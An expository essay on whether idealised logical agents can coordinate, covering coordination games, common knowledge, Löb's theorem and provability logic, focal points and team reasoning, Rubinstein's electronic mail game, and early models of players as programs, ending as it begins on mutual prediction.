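# Whether idealised logical agents can coordinate when they reason about each other's reasoning

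## Coordination games, provability and Löb's theorem

In a coordination game, each player does best by matching the other's choice, and there is more than one way to match. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road can pass equally safely by both keeping left or both keeping right. In ordinary life, people settle on an option through habit, law or a quick word. Theorists have asked what happens when players have none of these and can rely only on flawless reasoning about a partner who also reasons flawlessly. It isn't obvious that such players will match, or on which option. It also isn't obvious that the idea of an agent that reasons without error remains consistent once the agent reasons about itself.

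Game theorists have argued about perfectly rational players since the 1960s. In the 1980s some began to model the players as computer programs that receive each other's code before play starts. In the 2010s researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, described programs that search for mathematical proofs about what the other program will do. Their work relies on a few notions from game theory and on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic.

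### Three games

Game theorists write a simple game as a table. The rows are one player's options, the columns are the other's, and each cell holds two payoffs, the row player's first. In the Hi-Lo game, both players want to choose the same option, and one such match is better for both.

| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each player, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. High-High is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches to Low falls from 2 to 0, and Low-Low is one because a player who switches to High falls from 1 to 0. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses at random, picking High with probability 1/3, and earns 2/3 on average, which is less than either match would bring.

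The stag hunt adds risk. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, traces the story to Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. A group is hunting a deer, which they can catch only if everyone stays at their post, and a hare runs past one of the hunters. Rousseau didn't specify the value of each animal or the chances of catching it. Skyrms does, in the book that grew out of his 2001 address: a hunter's chance of catching a hare doesn't depend on the others, nobody can catch a deer alone, and a deer is worth much more than a hare. The following numbers fit these conditions for two hunters.

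| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Stag-stag and hare-hare are both Nash equilibria, and both hunters prefer the first. But hunting hare yields 3 whatever the other hunter does, while hunting stag yields 4 if the other also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. If p is the probability that the other hunts stag, hunting stag yields 4p on average, so it is the better choice only when p is above 3/4. In the Hi-Lo game, if p is the probability that the partner chooses High, High yields 2p on average and Low yields 1 − p, so High is the better choice when p is above 1/3. A player therefore needs much more confidence in the partner to hunt stag than to choose High.

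The Prisoner's Dilemma is not a coordination game, but most of the research on programs that read each other has used it.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes a 1988 account by Howard in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The usual payoffs of 3 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone complete the table. Defecting gives a higher payoff whether the other player cooperates (3 rather than 2) or defects (1 rather than 0), so the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The game becomes a coordination problem when each player can make cooperation conditional on the other's cooperation. If both adopt that policy, mutual cooperation and mutual defection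 are each consistent with it, and mutual cooperation is better for both.

The players' knowledge of each other matters as much as the payoffs. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits the first mathematical analysis to a 1967 technical report by Friedell and the first full philosophical analysis to David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). An earlier edition of the entry attributes this endless hierarchy, now the standard account, to Stephen Schiffer and adds that Lewis's definition implies it.

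The higher levels of the hierarchy can change what players do, even when they both know the table. Suppose that Ann and Bob are playing the stag hunt, and Ann suspects that Bob believes a hare is worth 5 to her. She then expects Bob to predict that she will hunt hare, and therefore to hunt hare himself, so she hunts hare too. Game theorists usually rule out such cases by assuming that the table and the players' rationality are common knowledge.

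### What an idealised logical agent can do

The assumption that players are perfectly rational leaves open what their reasoning consists of, but logic offers a precise substitute. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and inference rules, exact enough for a machine to check any proof step by step. An idealised logical agent is assumed to find every proof its formal system allows, with no limit on time or memory.

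*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) expresses this assumption by giving its agents an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given statement is provable. Even a very fast computer could not do this. It can list proofs one after another, so it will eventually find a proof if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and no program can determine in every case whether there is a proof to find. With the oracle, an agent can learn that no proof exists and take the default action specified for that case. The paper calls such agents computationally intractable and treats their unlimited power as a conceptual simplification, because versions of its results also exist for agents with a limit on proof length.

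An idealised agent can find every proof in its formal system but may still be unable to settle a question about its opponent, because any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

An agent of this sort also has to refer to itself, because it must work out how the opponent will act against it. A text cannot contain a complete quotation of itself, because it would have to be longer than itself. The solution is to store a piece of text once and use it twice. One example is this instruction: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it prints the whole instruction, including the quotation. Programmers call this quining, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 generalises it by showing that, for any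 computable operation on a program's text, some program performs that operation on its own text.

### Peano Arithmetic and the box

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal theory of the whole numbers. Its axioms govern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include the principle of induction: if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. "PA ⊢ A" means that PA proves A.

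Those axioms don't mention programs or proofs, so Kurt Gödel represented them by giving every formula, and every sequence of formulas, a code number. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation on symbols, and coding turns it into a calculation on numbers. So there is a formula of arithmetic that holds of two numbers p and x exactly when p codes a correct proof of the formula with code x. Putting "there is a p such that" in front of it gives a formula meaning "the formula with code x is provable in PA". For a particular statement A, logicians abbreviate this to □A, "A has a proof".

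Much of what follows depends on the difference between PA ⊢ A and □A, which are easy to confuse. The first is a statement about PA, made from outside it, while the second is itself a sentence of arithmetic, which PA may or may not prove.

The same coding can express programs in arithmetic. LaVictoire and colleagues represent an agent X as a formula with one blank, which is filled with the code number of the opponent Y. X cooperates with Y if the resulting sentence, X(Y), is true of the whole numbers, and defects if it is false. "X cooperates with Y" is then a sentence that PA might prove, and another agent can search for the proof.

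The diagonal lemma is the arithmetical counterpart of quining. For any formula C with one blank, there is a sentence B such that PA proves that B holds if and only if C holds of B's own code number. Löb (1955) constructs such a sentence in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*. Let φ be any sentence, and let t be the code number of the template "if the result of putting the number a into template number a is provable, then φ". Putting t in place of a gives the sentence "if the result of putting t into template number t is provable, then φ". The result of putting t into template number t is this very sentence, so substitution alone has produced a sentence that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ".

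Löb worked from a list of five conditions on provability. Later logicians usually work with three, which hold for all sentences A and B:

1. If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A. When PA proves something, it also proves that it is provable. A proof is a finite object, and PA can reproduce the calculation that checks it.
2. PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A, one can put them together into a proof of B, and PA proves this general fact about proofs.
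3. PA ⊢ □A → □□A. This is the first condition again, now as a theorem inside PA: if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

The principle □A → A, "if A is provable, then A", is missing from the list. Every theorem of PA is true of the whole numbers, so every sentence of this form is true, but Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 already show that PA can't prove all of them. The first theorem concerns a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. If PA is consistent, it does not prove that sentence, so the sentence is true. The second theorem states that if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥, "no contradiction is provable", where ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. This sentence expresses the consistency of PA and is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, which is the principle with ⊥ in place of A.

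An agent that searches for proofs in PA can prove that DefectBot, the program that defects against everyone, will defect. But as Barasz and colleagues point out, the agent cannot prove that "DefectBot cooperates" has no proof in PA. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a proof that some statement is unprovable in PA would amount to a proof that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out within PA. To prove this, the agent would need a stronger system, such as PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent.

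### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the mirror image of Gödel's sentence. Let H be a sentence for which PA proves H ↔ □H, so that H is equivalent to its own provability. Is H provable? At first sight nothing decides the question. If H is provable, it is true, as it should be. If H isn't provable, it is false, and that seems to fit too. Löb's answer was that H is provable, and at the suggestion of the referee he published a more general result:

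If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, if PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ", then PA proves φ. The proof uses the sentence ψ from the template above, which is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Löb first observed that a proof of ψ would lead to a proof of φ, because if PA proves ψ, it also proves □ψ by the first condition, and φ follows from ψ and □ψ together. He then showed that PA can carry out this argument itself, as in lines 1 to 7 below. PA proves every line below.

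1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). The diagonal lemma supplies such a ψ.
2. ψ → (□ψ → φ). This is one direction of line 1: if ψ holds, then the provability of ψ implies φ.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)). PA proves line 2, so by the first condition it proves that line 2 is provable.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). The second condition moves the box inside: if ψ has a proof, then "if ψ is provable, then φ" has a proof.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). The second condition applies once more, on the right-hand side: if ψ has a proof, and "ψ is provable" has one too, then φ has a proof.
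6. □ψ → □□ψ. This is the third condition. If ψ has a proof, then "ψ is provable" has one.
7. □ψ → □φ. Line 6 provides the extra proof that line 5 required, so a proof of ψ is enough to guarantee a proof of φ.
8. □φ → φ. This is the hypothesis of the theorem, and the argument has not needed it until now.
9. □ψ → φ. Lines 7 and 8 together: if ψ is provable, φ is provable, and so φ holds.
10. ψ. Line 9 is exactly the right-hand side of line 1, so PA proves the left-hand side.
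11. □ψ. PA has proved ψ, so by the first condition it proves that ψ is provable.
12. φ. This follows from lines 9 and 11.

The proof looks fallacious, and Löb noted that a closely related argument leads to paradox. Take any sentence A, and let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A." If B is true, then A is true. But that is what B asserts, so B is true, and hence A is true. This argument "proves" any sentence, without using the word "not". Löb's theorem avoids the paradox because it concerns provability instead of truth. The paradox relies on the step from "A is true" to A, which is available for every sentence. The corresponding step in the proof is line 8, from □φ to φ, and PA has it only for those φ that satisfy the theorem's hypothesis.

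Löb's theorem shows that a system such as PA can prove surprisingly little about its own reliability. The formula □φ → φ means that if PA proves φ, then φ is true, and PA proves this formula only when it also proves φ. The second incompleteness theorem follows by taking φ to be ⊥. Since □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which expresses PA's consistency, PA would prove a contradiction if it proved its own consistency.

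The other part is more useful for coordination. Imagine a machine that looks for a PA proof of φ, the sentence "the lamp will light". It switches the lamp on if there is a proof and otherwise leaves it off. As with Henkin's sentence, two outcomes look equally coherent. Either there is a proof and the lamp lights, or there is none and the lamp stays dark. PA can prove from the machine's design that if φ is provable, the lamp will light, which is □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem PA then proves φ, so the machine finds a proof and the lamp lights. If the machine instead lights the lamp when it finds a proof that the lamp will stay dark, then "the lamp will stay dark" is Gödel's sentence. If PA is consistent, there is no such proof and the lamp stays dark, but PA cannot prove that it will.

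By Löb's theorem, if PA proves that a statement would be true if it were provable, then PA proves the statement. This is why FairBot, the agent that cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, cooperates with a copy of itself. The theorem applies because PA proves the implication from provability to truth, which it can do only if the rule the machine or agent follows is open to inspection. If a hunter would hunt stag on finding a proof that both hunters will, but PA cannot prove this about the hunter, Löb's theorem does not apply.

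### The logic GL

Arguments about □ rarely depend on the details of code numbers, and logicians have collected the general laws in a system of their own. The logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, has sentence letters, the ordinary connectives and □. Its axioms are the tautologies of propositional logic, the distribution law □(A → B) → (□A → □B), and one special axiom:

□(□φ → φ) → □φ.

This special axiom is Löb's theorem as PA proves it about itself: if "φ follows from its own provability" has a proof, then φ has a proof. The two rules of inference allow one to infer B from A and A → B, and □A from a theorem A. The third derivability condition, □A → □□A, needs no axiom of its own, since it follows from the special axiom by substituting "A and □A" for φ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the special axiom first appeared as a principle of modal logic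 in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not deal with arithmetic.

Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL is complete for PA. A formula is a theorem of GL exactly when PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic. *A primer on provability logic*, an introduction for researchers who study proof-searching agents, therefore recommends working out an argument in whichever of the two systems is easier and carrying it over to the other. Working in GL is useful because a program can decide for every formula whether GL proves it, which no program can do for PA and every sentence of arithmetic.

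GL also allows a sentence to be defined in terms of itself, provided that it occurs only inside boxes in its definition. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that every such definition has a solution that does not mention the sentence being defined, and that any two solutions are provably equivalent. Gödel's sentence, p ↔ ¬□p, has the solution ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA. Henkin's sentence, p ↔ □p, has a tautology as its solution. It cannot also have the solution ⊥, because PA would then prove ⊥ ↔ □⊥, and hence ¬□⊥, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. The result extends to several sentences defined in terms of one another, as when two agents each act on proofs about the other. If the agents' definitions have this form, the pair can behave in only one way, however many Nash equilibria the game has.

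Provability is a poor substitute for knowledge in one respect. Logicians normally accept that whatever an agent knows is true, and many systems for reasoning about knowledge include this as the axiom □A → A, with the box read as "the agent knows". Adding that axiom to GL would make it inconsistent: □⊥ → ⊥ would be a theorem, then □(□⊥ → ⊥) by the second rule, then □⊥ by the special axiom, and finally ⊥. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it misguided to combine the two notions in a single modal system. Players with common knowledge of each other's rationality can assume that whatever either of them knows is true. An agent that can be certain only of what it proves in PA cannot assume in general that its own conclusions are true, or those of a partner who also reasons in PA.

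## 1960–1990: what perfect rationality alone says about coordination

Players with common knowledge of each other's rationality can assume more about a partner than an agent confined to PA can, but they cannot deduce from this knowledge alone that they should choose High in the Hi-Lo game. In this game, each player gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. Most people find the choice too obvious to discuss. Sugden writes in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that the Australian lawyer and philosopher David Hodgson was the first to notice the difficulty, in a 1967 book on utilitarianism.

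### Why reasoning about the partner does not lead to High

Suppose Ann and Bob are playing. Ann should choose High if she thinks the probability that Bob will choose High is above 1/3. She knows Bob is rational, but from this she can conclude only that he will choose High if he thinks the same about her. To find out what he expects of her, she can reconstruct his reasoning, but he is trying to reconstruct hers. At each step, she has to work out what one player expects before she can work out what the other will choose, and she never reaches a fact that would settle any of these questions.

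The same chain of reasoning supports Low equally well. If Ann expects Bob to choose Low because she thinks he expects her to choose Low, and so on, and Bob reasons the same way, then both choose Low. Each makes the best choice given their expectations, and those expectations are correct. Common knowledge of the payoffs and of rationality therefore does not rule out this outcome.

In *Convention*, Lewis (1969) called an expectation about what someone will do a first-order expectation, an expectation about someone else's first-order expectation a second-order one, and so on. Ann can reason down from an expectation of any order about High. For example, if she thinks Bob expects her to choose High, she can infer that he will choose High, so she should too. But she needs such an expectation to start from, and it must come from something other than the payoffs, such as an agreement or past experience.

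Lewis thought that coordination was more or less trivial when a game of this kind has only one equilibrium. Margaret Gilbert, a philosopher of social life, disagreed. In *Rationality, coordination, and convention* (1990), she argues that rational agents will not necessarily reach even a unique Nash equilibrium, or a unique outcome that all of them most prefer. When a player's best choice depends on what the partner does, the player still needs a reason to expect the partner to play their part in the equilibrium.

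Michael Scriven pointed out that two agents cannot both act on complete and accurate reconstructions of each other's reasoning. Lewis suggested that the obstacle was time, because each agent needs longer the longer the other takes. But even with unlimited time, neither Ann nor Bob would finish, because Ann's reconstruction would contain Bob's, which would contain Ann's, and so on. Agents that look for a proof about their partner, instead of rerunning the partner's reasoning, can use Löb's theorem to avoid this regress.

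The difficulty arises even when the players are not selfish. Sugden illustrates this with two footballers in the same team. One has the ball and can pass to the left or the right, and the other must start running before seeing the pass. The chance of a goal is 10 per cent if both go left, 11 per cent if both go right, and zero otherwise. The day before the match, their coach tells them both to go right, because this gives the best chance of scoring. The player with the ball replies that right is a good move for him only if his team-mate goes right, and that the coach's advice gives his team-mate no more reason to go right than it gives him.

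Hodgson's own players were act-utilitarians, people who always do whatever has the best consequences overall. He argued that a society of perfect act-utilitarians would lose the benefits of truth-telling. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* lays out the steps. Telling the truth is valuable because people expect to hear it, and an act-utilitarian tells the truth only when doing so has the best consequences. So the speaker has a reason to be truthful only if the hearer expects truth, and the hearer has a reason to expect it only if the speaker has a reason to be truthful. Lewis replied in 1972 that Hodgson had tacitly assumed that these people know nothing beyond what his description states. Real utilitarians might also know that their neighbours usually tell the truth, which would be reason enough to expect it. This defends utilitarianism well, but Lewis thereby concedes that rationality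 alone does not supply that knowledge.

### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling had already described how people coordinate without talking by looking for an option that stands out, which he called a focal point and Lewis later called a salient option. The philosopher David Gauthier gave an example in 1975, which Sugden retells. It is 1910, and a traveller from Leicester has told a friend to meet her train in London at five past twelve. They realise, when it is too late to communicate, that two trains arrive then, a Midland train at St Pancras and a Great Central train at Marylebone. Neither cares which station they meet at, but the Midland runs more trains and carries more passengers, so it is the one that comes to mind, and both go to St Pancras.

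Schelling put puzzles like this to an informal sample of people, who did much better than chance, and controlled experiments with money at stake later confirmed his findings. He insisted that following such clues is rational. A theory based only on payoffs cannot distinguish between the two stations, so it can recommend nothing better than that each friend toss a coin, and they then meet only half the time. Schelling thought a theory of rational play should help people coordinate at least as well as they do without it.

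Gilbert (1989), in *Rationality and Salience*, argues that an option's standing out gives a rational agent no reason to choose it. If she is right, focal points do not solve the Hi-Lo game either, even though High stands out because it is better for both players. Her rational agent makes no mistaken inferences, uses all the relevant information, acts on the balance of reasons and tries to do as well as possible by their own ranking of the outcomes. In her main example, a kidnapper puts two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells and gives each a board with four coloured buttons. They go free if they press the same colour and die if they do not. A radio programme about a party with a red theme then makes red stand out for both, and each knows that it stands out for the other.

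Sally can infer that she should press red if Joe does. But Joe is in exactly her position, so whether he presses red depends on what he expects her to do, and the regress begins again. Probabilities don't help her, because nothing she knows about Joe's rationality makes red more likely than blue. She could assume that he will probably press red, but she could equally well assume that he will probably press blue. Gilbert also describes a case in which the radio announces that Sally and Joe both have a phobia of red and will avoid it no matter what. The announced phobia makes red stand out more than ever, but it also means that neither will choose it.

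Gilbert accepts that people choose what stands out and benefit from doing so. She attributes the choice to an unreasoned pull, which evolution may have favoured. Lewis had noted that people need not actually feel this pull, as long as each believes that the others will choose the salient option as a last resort. Gilbert and Schelling therefore disagree less than they seem to. Schelling's advice is sound for someone who knows that their partner has human habits, but it has no basis for Gilbert's players, who know only that their partner is rational.

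### Payoff dominance and team reasoning

One response is to add the missing step to the definition of rationality. Gauthier proposed a Principle of Coordination: if one equilibrium payoff-dominates all the others, each player should do their part in it. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if no player is worse off in it and at least one is better off. High-High payoff-dominates both Low-Low and the equilibrium in which the players choose at random, so under the principle each player should choose High.

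Gauthier also used the principle to explain focal points without letting players act on salience directly. The two friends could think of their options as "seek the station that stands out" and "ignore what stands out and pick at random". Suppose meeting is worth 5 to each. If both seek the salient station, they are certain to meet and get 5. If either picks at random, they meet half the time and get 2.5 on average. The new table has one best equilibrium, and the principle selects it. Gilbert replied that each player has a reason to redescribe the problem this way only if the other will do so too.

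Sugden objects to the principle itself, which Gauthier considered consistent with ordinary utility maximisation. A utility maximiser in Ann's position has reason to choose High only if she expects Bob to choose High. The principle would justify that expectation if Bob were certain to follow it, but his individual rationality doesn't require him to. Sugden compares this way of theorising to assuming an authoritative book that gives each player one recommendation for every game. If everyone knows and accepts the book, its recommendations must form a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise someone would do better by disobeying. But both players choosing Low is also a Nash equilibrium, so the book could recommend that instead.

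The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave payoff dominance priority over a second criterion, risk dominance, in their 1988 general theory of equilibrium selection. In a symmetric game with two options, the risk-dominant option is the one with the higher average payoff if the partner is equally likely to choose either. In the Hi-Lo game, High averages 1 and Low averages 1/2, so High is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. In the stag hunt, stag averages 2 and hare averages 3, so hare is risk-dominant even though stag is payoff-dominant.

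An example from Lewis shows how much players may have to trust one another to follow payoff dominance. A millionaire offers to divide his fortune equally among a thousand men if each of them sends him $10, but if even one does not, he keeps whatever he has received. Everyone does best if everyone sends the money, but Lewis says that he would keep his $10. Harsanyi later gave up payoff dominance and built a theory on risk dominance alone.

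Building on Hodgson's argument, Sugden and the economist Michael Bacharach developed a different remedy, the theory of team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", whereas an ordinary rational player asks "What should I do, given what I expect the others to do?" The team reasoner finds the combination of choices that is best for the group and then does their own part in it. In the Hi-Lo game, that combination is High-High, so each player chooses High. The regress never starts, because a team reasoner does not need to predict the partner's choice before deciding which combination is best.

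Sugden accepts that this is a new account of rationality. He writes that the Principle of Coordination, if it is a principle of rationality at all, belongs to a non-standard kind that can answer a question about "we". A critic can therefore ask why Ann should adopt the group's point of view. If her reason is that Bob will adopt it, she still has to predict Bob. If she adopts it without considering what Bob will do, she may do badly in a riskier game such as the stag hunt, where a team reasoner who hunts stag catches nothing if her partner hunts hare. This risk matters little in the Hi-Lo game, because High is the better choice even if her partner tosses a coin.

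Gilbert thought that players may need the kind of commitment an agreement creates, and she understood social conventions as principles that a group has jointly accepted. *Coordination and Hyperrationality* (2018) argues that this requirement is too strong. The paper accepts that agents who respond only to utility may fail to coordinate, but argues that where rationality permits several choices, fully rational agents may use that permission to coordinate without a jointly accepted principle. This shows that rational players can choose High, but not that they must, so Ann still cannot deduce Bob's choice from his rationality.

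### The symmetry argument

The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport put forward a more direct argument in the 1960s, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularised it in 1983 under the name superrationality. Two perfect reasoners who face the same problem will reach the same answer, so each can ignore every outcome in which their choices differ and should choose as if choosing for both.

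In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 1, this means cooperating. Most game theorists reject the conclusion. Ann's choice does not cause Bob's, and whichever choice he makes, she gets 1 more by defecting. If defecting is rational for both players, they still reach the same answer, as the argument's first premise requires. The dispute is over what Ann may infer from that premise, which implies that the two choices will in fact match. Critics of the argument say that when Ann judges an option she may not take, she must hold Bob's choice fixed. Defenders say that an outcome in which perfect reasoners differ is impossible and should not count. Ken Binmore's objection, which concerns what players may suppose about choices they will not make, is part of the same dispute.

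Hofstadter tried a version of the game on twenty friends, each of whom made a single choice to be used against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If only one player defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. All twenty would have earned $57 each if everyone had cooperated. The result shows that clever people who know the same facts need not reach the same answer, though it is little evidence about perfect reasoners.

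The argument works best in the Hi-Lo game. If the players are sure to match, the only possible payoffs are 2 and 1, so each should choose High. Neither would gain by switching if the other chooses High, so the objection from the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't arise. The conclusion is the same if the players can randomise. If both choose High with probability x, each gets 2x² + (1 − x)² on average, which is greatest when x is 1.

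Even here the argument assumes that the problem has exactly one rational answer, which common knowledge of rationality does not guarantee. If there were more than one, two perfect reasoners might reach different ones. Sugden finds the same hidden premise in Gauthier's account of rational choice, and the dispute is over whether it is true of the Hi-Lo game. Perfect reasoners are guaranteed to agree only on what reason requires, unless they are exact copies. Two copies of one deterministic reasoner, given identical information, will match even on an arbitrary choice between left and right.

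The argument doesn't help when players have to choose differently. Lewis and Gilbert both discuss a telephone call that is cut off. If one person calls back and the other waits, they are reconnected and each gets 1. Otherwise, each gets 0. If both must make the same choice, they get 0 whether they call or wait, so the best they can do is randomise. If each calls back with probability x, they reconnect with probability 2x(1 − x), which is at most 1/2, when x is 1/2. If they had agreed who should call back, they would have reconnected every time.

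The players might try to restore the symmetry by describing their options differently. Lewis points out that the players' actions in an equilibrium can always be described as the same action. Here the options could be "call back if and only if you made the original call" and "call back if and only if you did not". The players now succeed if they choose the same rule, just as two drivers succeed if they both keep left or both keep right. But the two rules are equally good, so the players can't use the symmetry argument to choose between them. They also can't use it to choose a description, although what it recommends depends on the description they use.

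### Messages that never produce common knowledge

So far the players have had common knowledge of the payoffs and have lacked only a reason to expect one equilibrium over another. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes players who know the payoffs and a great deal about each other's knowledge, but do not have common knowledge of the payoffs. Perfect reasoning leads these players away from the better outcome.

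The world is in one of two states, and each player chooses A or B. In state a, the players want to both choose A.

| **State a** | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 0, −4 |
| **B** | −4, 0 | 0, 0 |

In state b, they want to match on B.

| **State b** | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | 0, −4 |
| **B** | −4, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, state a has probability 0.51 and state b has probability 0.49. Of the two players, Ann and Bob, only Ann learns the state. In state a, her computer sends nothing. In state b, it sends Bob's computer a message, Bob's computer automatically confirms it, Ann's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and chooses A or B. In both states,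 a player who chooses B alone loses 4, while a player who chooses A loses nothing.

When ε is 1 per cent, the computers send a hundred messages on average in state b. Both players then know the state, know that the other knows it, and so on through dozens of levels. The following steps show that they will not choose B, although this knowledge seems sufficient.

1. Ann's computer has sent nothing. She knows that state a holds. A is at least as good as B whatever Bob does, and better if there is any chance that he chooses A, so she chooses A.
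2. Bob's computer has sent nothing. Either state a holds, which has probability 0.51, or state b holds and Ann's message got lost, which has probability 0.49ε. State a is much more likely, and Ann chooses A there, so Bob chooses A.
3. Ann's computer has sent one message. She knows that state b holds but has received no confirmation. Either her message got lost, with probability ε, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The first is slightly more likely, so there is a better than even chance that Bob has received nothing and will choose A. If Ann chooses B, she loses 4 in that case and gains at most 2 in the other, which makes an average loss of more than 1. She chooses A and gets 0.
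4. Bob's computer has sent one message. He knows that state b holds, but either his confirmation got lost or Ann's next message did. Again the first is slightly more likely, and by step 3 Ann then chooses A. Bob chooses A.

The same calculation applies to every higher number of messages. A player who has sent n messages thinks it slightly more likely that the last one never arrived than that its confirmation was lost, and the partner has already been shown to choose A if it never arrived. So both choose A in state b, however many confirmations they exchange. Their average payoff is 1.02, all of it from state a. If Ann chose B in state b, and Bob chose B whenever he received a message, then with ε at 1 per cent Ann would average about 1.97 and Bob about 1.99. But Ann would abandon this plan whenever her first message went unconfirmed, and the same reasoning would then lead both players back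 to A in every case.

The game is a version of the coordinated attack problem from computer science. Two generals camp on opposite hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone is defeated. They can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. If the first general sends a plan, he will not attack until he knows that it arrived. The second general knows this, so she will not attack until she knows that her confirmation arrived, and no number of confirmations is enough. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses explained the difficulty in terms of common knowledge. Two parties who act simultaneously under a joint plan have common knowledge that they are acting, but messages that might get lost cannot create common knowledge.

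The generals demand certainty because they insist on never attacking alone. Rubinstein's players accept risks, since they maximise their average payoff, but near certainty is still not enough for them to coordinate. They fail because the loss from choosing B alone is larger than the gain from matching on B. If choosing B alone carried no loss, Ann would risk nothing by choosing it whenever she knew that state b held, and Bob would risk nothing by choosing it whenever he had received a message.

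*Faulty Communication* finds that the failure persists with more realistic timing and with more than two players, and that it may persist when players decide for themselves whether to send messages. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) changes who hears from whom by introducing a mediator. Both players then learn about the state in the same way, and they can coordinate on the risky option if messages rarely get lost. Suppose that in state b the mediator sends each player one message, with no confirmations. If each player chooses B on receiving it, a player who receives one can expect 2(1 − ε) − 4ε from choosing B, which is positive as long as ε is below 1/3. These players can coordinate on B even though they know less about each other's knowledge than Ann and Bob do after a hundred messages.

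Common knowledge of rationality also contributes to the failure. Step 2 requires Bob to know that Ann is rational, step 3 requires Ann to know that he knows this, and each later step requires one more level. If the players' confidence in each other's reasoning stops after ten levels, so does the argument, and a player whose computer has sent twenty messages cannot prove that the partner will choose A. B is then reasonable again for anyone who expects the partner to choose it.

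## 1984–2006: perfect reasoners modelled as machines

A player who knows only that the partner is rational does not know how the partner thinks. In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), the economist Ken Binmore objected to theories in which a rational player considers only opponents who reason in the same way. In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, he compared such a player to a bridge expert who usually loses and blames bad luck, since his play would have won if the others had played correctly. Binmore thought that a rational player should be able to exploit bad play, and must therefore be able to reason about opponents unlike themselves. He suggested modelling the players as computing machines, so that the game can begin with an exchange of the machines' code numbers, which gives each player a full description of the other.

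### Players as programs

The machines are Turing machines, mathematical models of a computer with unlimited memory. Each one follows a finite list of rules for reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. According to Church's thesis, which most logicians accept, a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that has a step-by-step method. A finite list of rules can be turned into a single number, as Gödel did with formulas. Binmore pictured players with these numbers written on their foreheads.

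Rubinstein (1998), in *Computability Constraints in Games*, explains why a model cannot allow every possible way of responding to an opponent, whether or not a machine could follow it. Call a complete way of responding to opponents a type. If there are n types and two options, there are 2ⁿ ways of assigning an option to each type, which is always more than n. Cantor proved that the same holds for infinite collections, so no collection of types can include every way of responding to its own members. Modelling players as programs avoids the problem because each program is a finite text, and many ways of responding have no program.

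The change also removes an unclear assumption. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that "each player knows that the others are rational" has no definite meaning until someone defines "rational". In his model, players know each other's programs instead, and those programs need not play well. But a program may run for ever without choosing, so the rules must cover that case. Howard sets a time limit, while Rubinstein gives each player a default action to take if the machine never stops or its answer is not one of the options.

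### Mutual prediction

In some games, two players cannot both predict each other perfectly, even if each can read the other's code. In matching pennies, for example, Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann wins if the choices match, and Bob wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

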